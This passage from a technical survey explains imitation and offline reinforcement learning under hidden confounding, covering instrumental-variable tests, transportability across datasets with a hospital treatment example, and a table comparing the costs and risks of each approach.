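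The tests used 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, in a ticket-pricing simulation and three robot tasks. DML-IL achieved higher reward than cloning and ResiduIL, an earlier method that removes the noise but does not account for the expert's private information. In the pricing task, cloning did little better than random play, whether or not it was given the history. DML-IL was only about as good as ResiduIL in that task at k = 20, because a history that ends 20 steps ago contains little information about current demand. The paper warns that k generally cannot be verified from data, and that the method does not suit healthcare, where confounding is typically not additive.

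*Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* gives a test for how far back a state must be to serve as a valid instrument. For each earlier state, its method, C2L, finds a rule whose errors average zero given that state, then checks whether the errors are completely independent of it. If they are not, the state is an invalid instrument.

The test can fail to detect an invalid instrument. If all relationships are linear and all noise follows a bell curve, errors that are uncorrelated with a state are also independent of it, so every candidate passes. This would happen in the drone example if the wind followed a bell curve. The paper proves that, given unlimited data, the test is exact for linear models in which some noise does not follow a bell curve, and for nonlinear models under a technical condition on the errors. With little data, the test is weak and will tend to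 choose a state that is too recent, because the search starts with the most recent state and stops at the first one that passes. The paper reports that C2L found valid instruments and learned better policies than the baseline in three simulated environments. Once C2L has chosen an instrument, it can learn the policy with a simulator or entirely offline.

### Data from other places

A second dataset can supply information missing from the first. Suppose a trial elsewhere recorded how ill each patient was, and found that a treatment cures 70 per cent of mild cases and 30 per cent of severe ones. In the trial, 80 per cent of patients were mild cases, so the overall cure rate was 62 per cent. If half of the patients at another hospital are mild cases, treating everyone there should cure 50 per cent, the average of the two rates. The hospital needs to know only what share of its patients are mild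 cases, not which of its past patients were mild.

This calculation assumes that the treatment works equally well in both places for equally ill patients. Transportability theory provides rules for such calculations, using a causal diagram that marks every mechanism that may differ between places. If the trial had more experienced nurses and nobody marked this difference, the estimate of 50 per cent could be too high. Nobody could detect the error from the trial data and the share of mild cases alone.

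*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) extends this to several datasets that may all be confounded. One dataset might contain a good instrument and another a good proxy, so that together they identify a policy's value in the target environment even though neither could alone. Like P3O, the method estimates bridge functions, then chooses the policy whose lowest value consistent with the data is highest. Using the lowest value accounts for limited data but not for mistakes in the causal diagram.

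For single decisions and simple linear models, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the sample size. For sequences of decisions, the method also assumes linear functions and normally distributed transitions. If it is unknown which mechanisms the environments share, a weaker option is to minimise the worst-case regret over mixtures of the source environments. Liao and colleagues attribute this approach to Carranza and Athey, and note that it does not identify how the target environment works.

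### Costs, risks and the role of offline data

The table compares the options. "Expert's behaviour" means that the imitator approaches it as the episode reveals the hidden variable.

| Added information | Only offline data? | What the learner can reach | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards from its own actions | No | Best available policy | Bad outcomes during trials | Demonstrations may not speed up learning |
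| Answers from the expert | No | Expert's behaviour | The expert's time | Hidden variable changes mid-episode |
| Practice without rewards | No | Expert's behaviour | Access to the environment | Hidden variable changes mid-episode |
| Very long, varied demonstrations | Yes | Expert's behaviour | Far more data per episode | Expert never tries some actions |
| Own trials plus offline bounds | No | Best available policy, sometimes sooner | Some bad outcomes during trials | Γ too small, so the best action goes untried |
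| Instruments from the history | Yes | Expert's average action given the history | Knowledge of how the noise works | Noise lasts longer than assumed |
| Data from other places | Yes | Nearly the best available policy | Several datasets and a causal diagram | An unmarked difference between places |

Trials are easy to justify for a recommender system, where a bad suggestion does little harm, and much harder to justify in intensive care. A hospital may therefore prefer an offline method, even though it then has to defend more assumptions.

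Offline data can be sufficient when the hidden variable is restricted or records from elsewhere are added, as in the table's three offline options. Ruan and colleagues' theorem concerns a different situation, in which there is only a single record of an expert's behaviour and a fresh hidden variable may affect the action, the reward and the next state without limit. Even online access is not always sufficient. To match an expert whose private information is new at every step, the imitator would need a sensor that captures it, or would have to leave those decisions to the expert.
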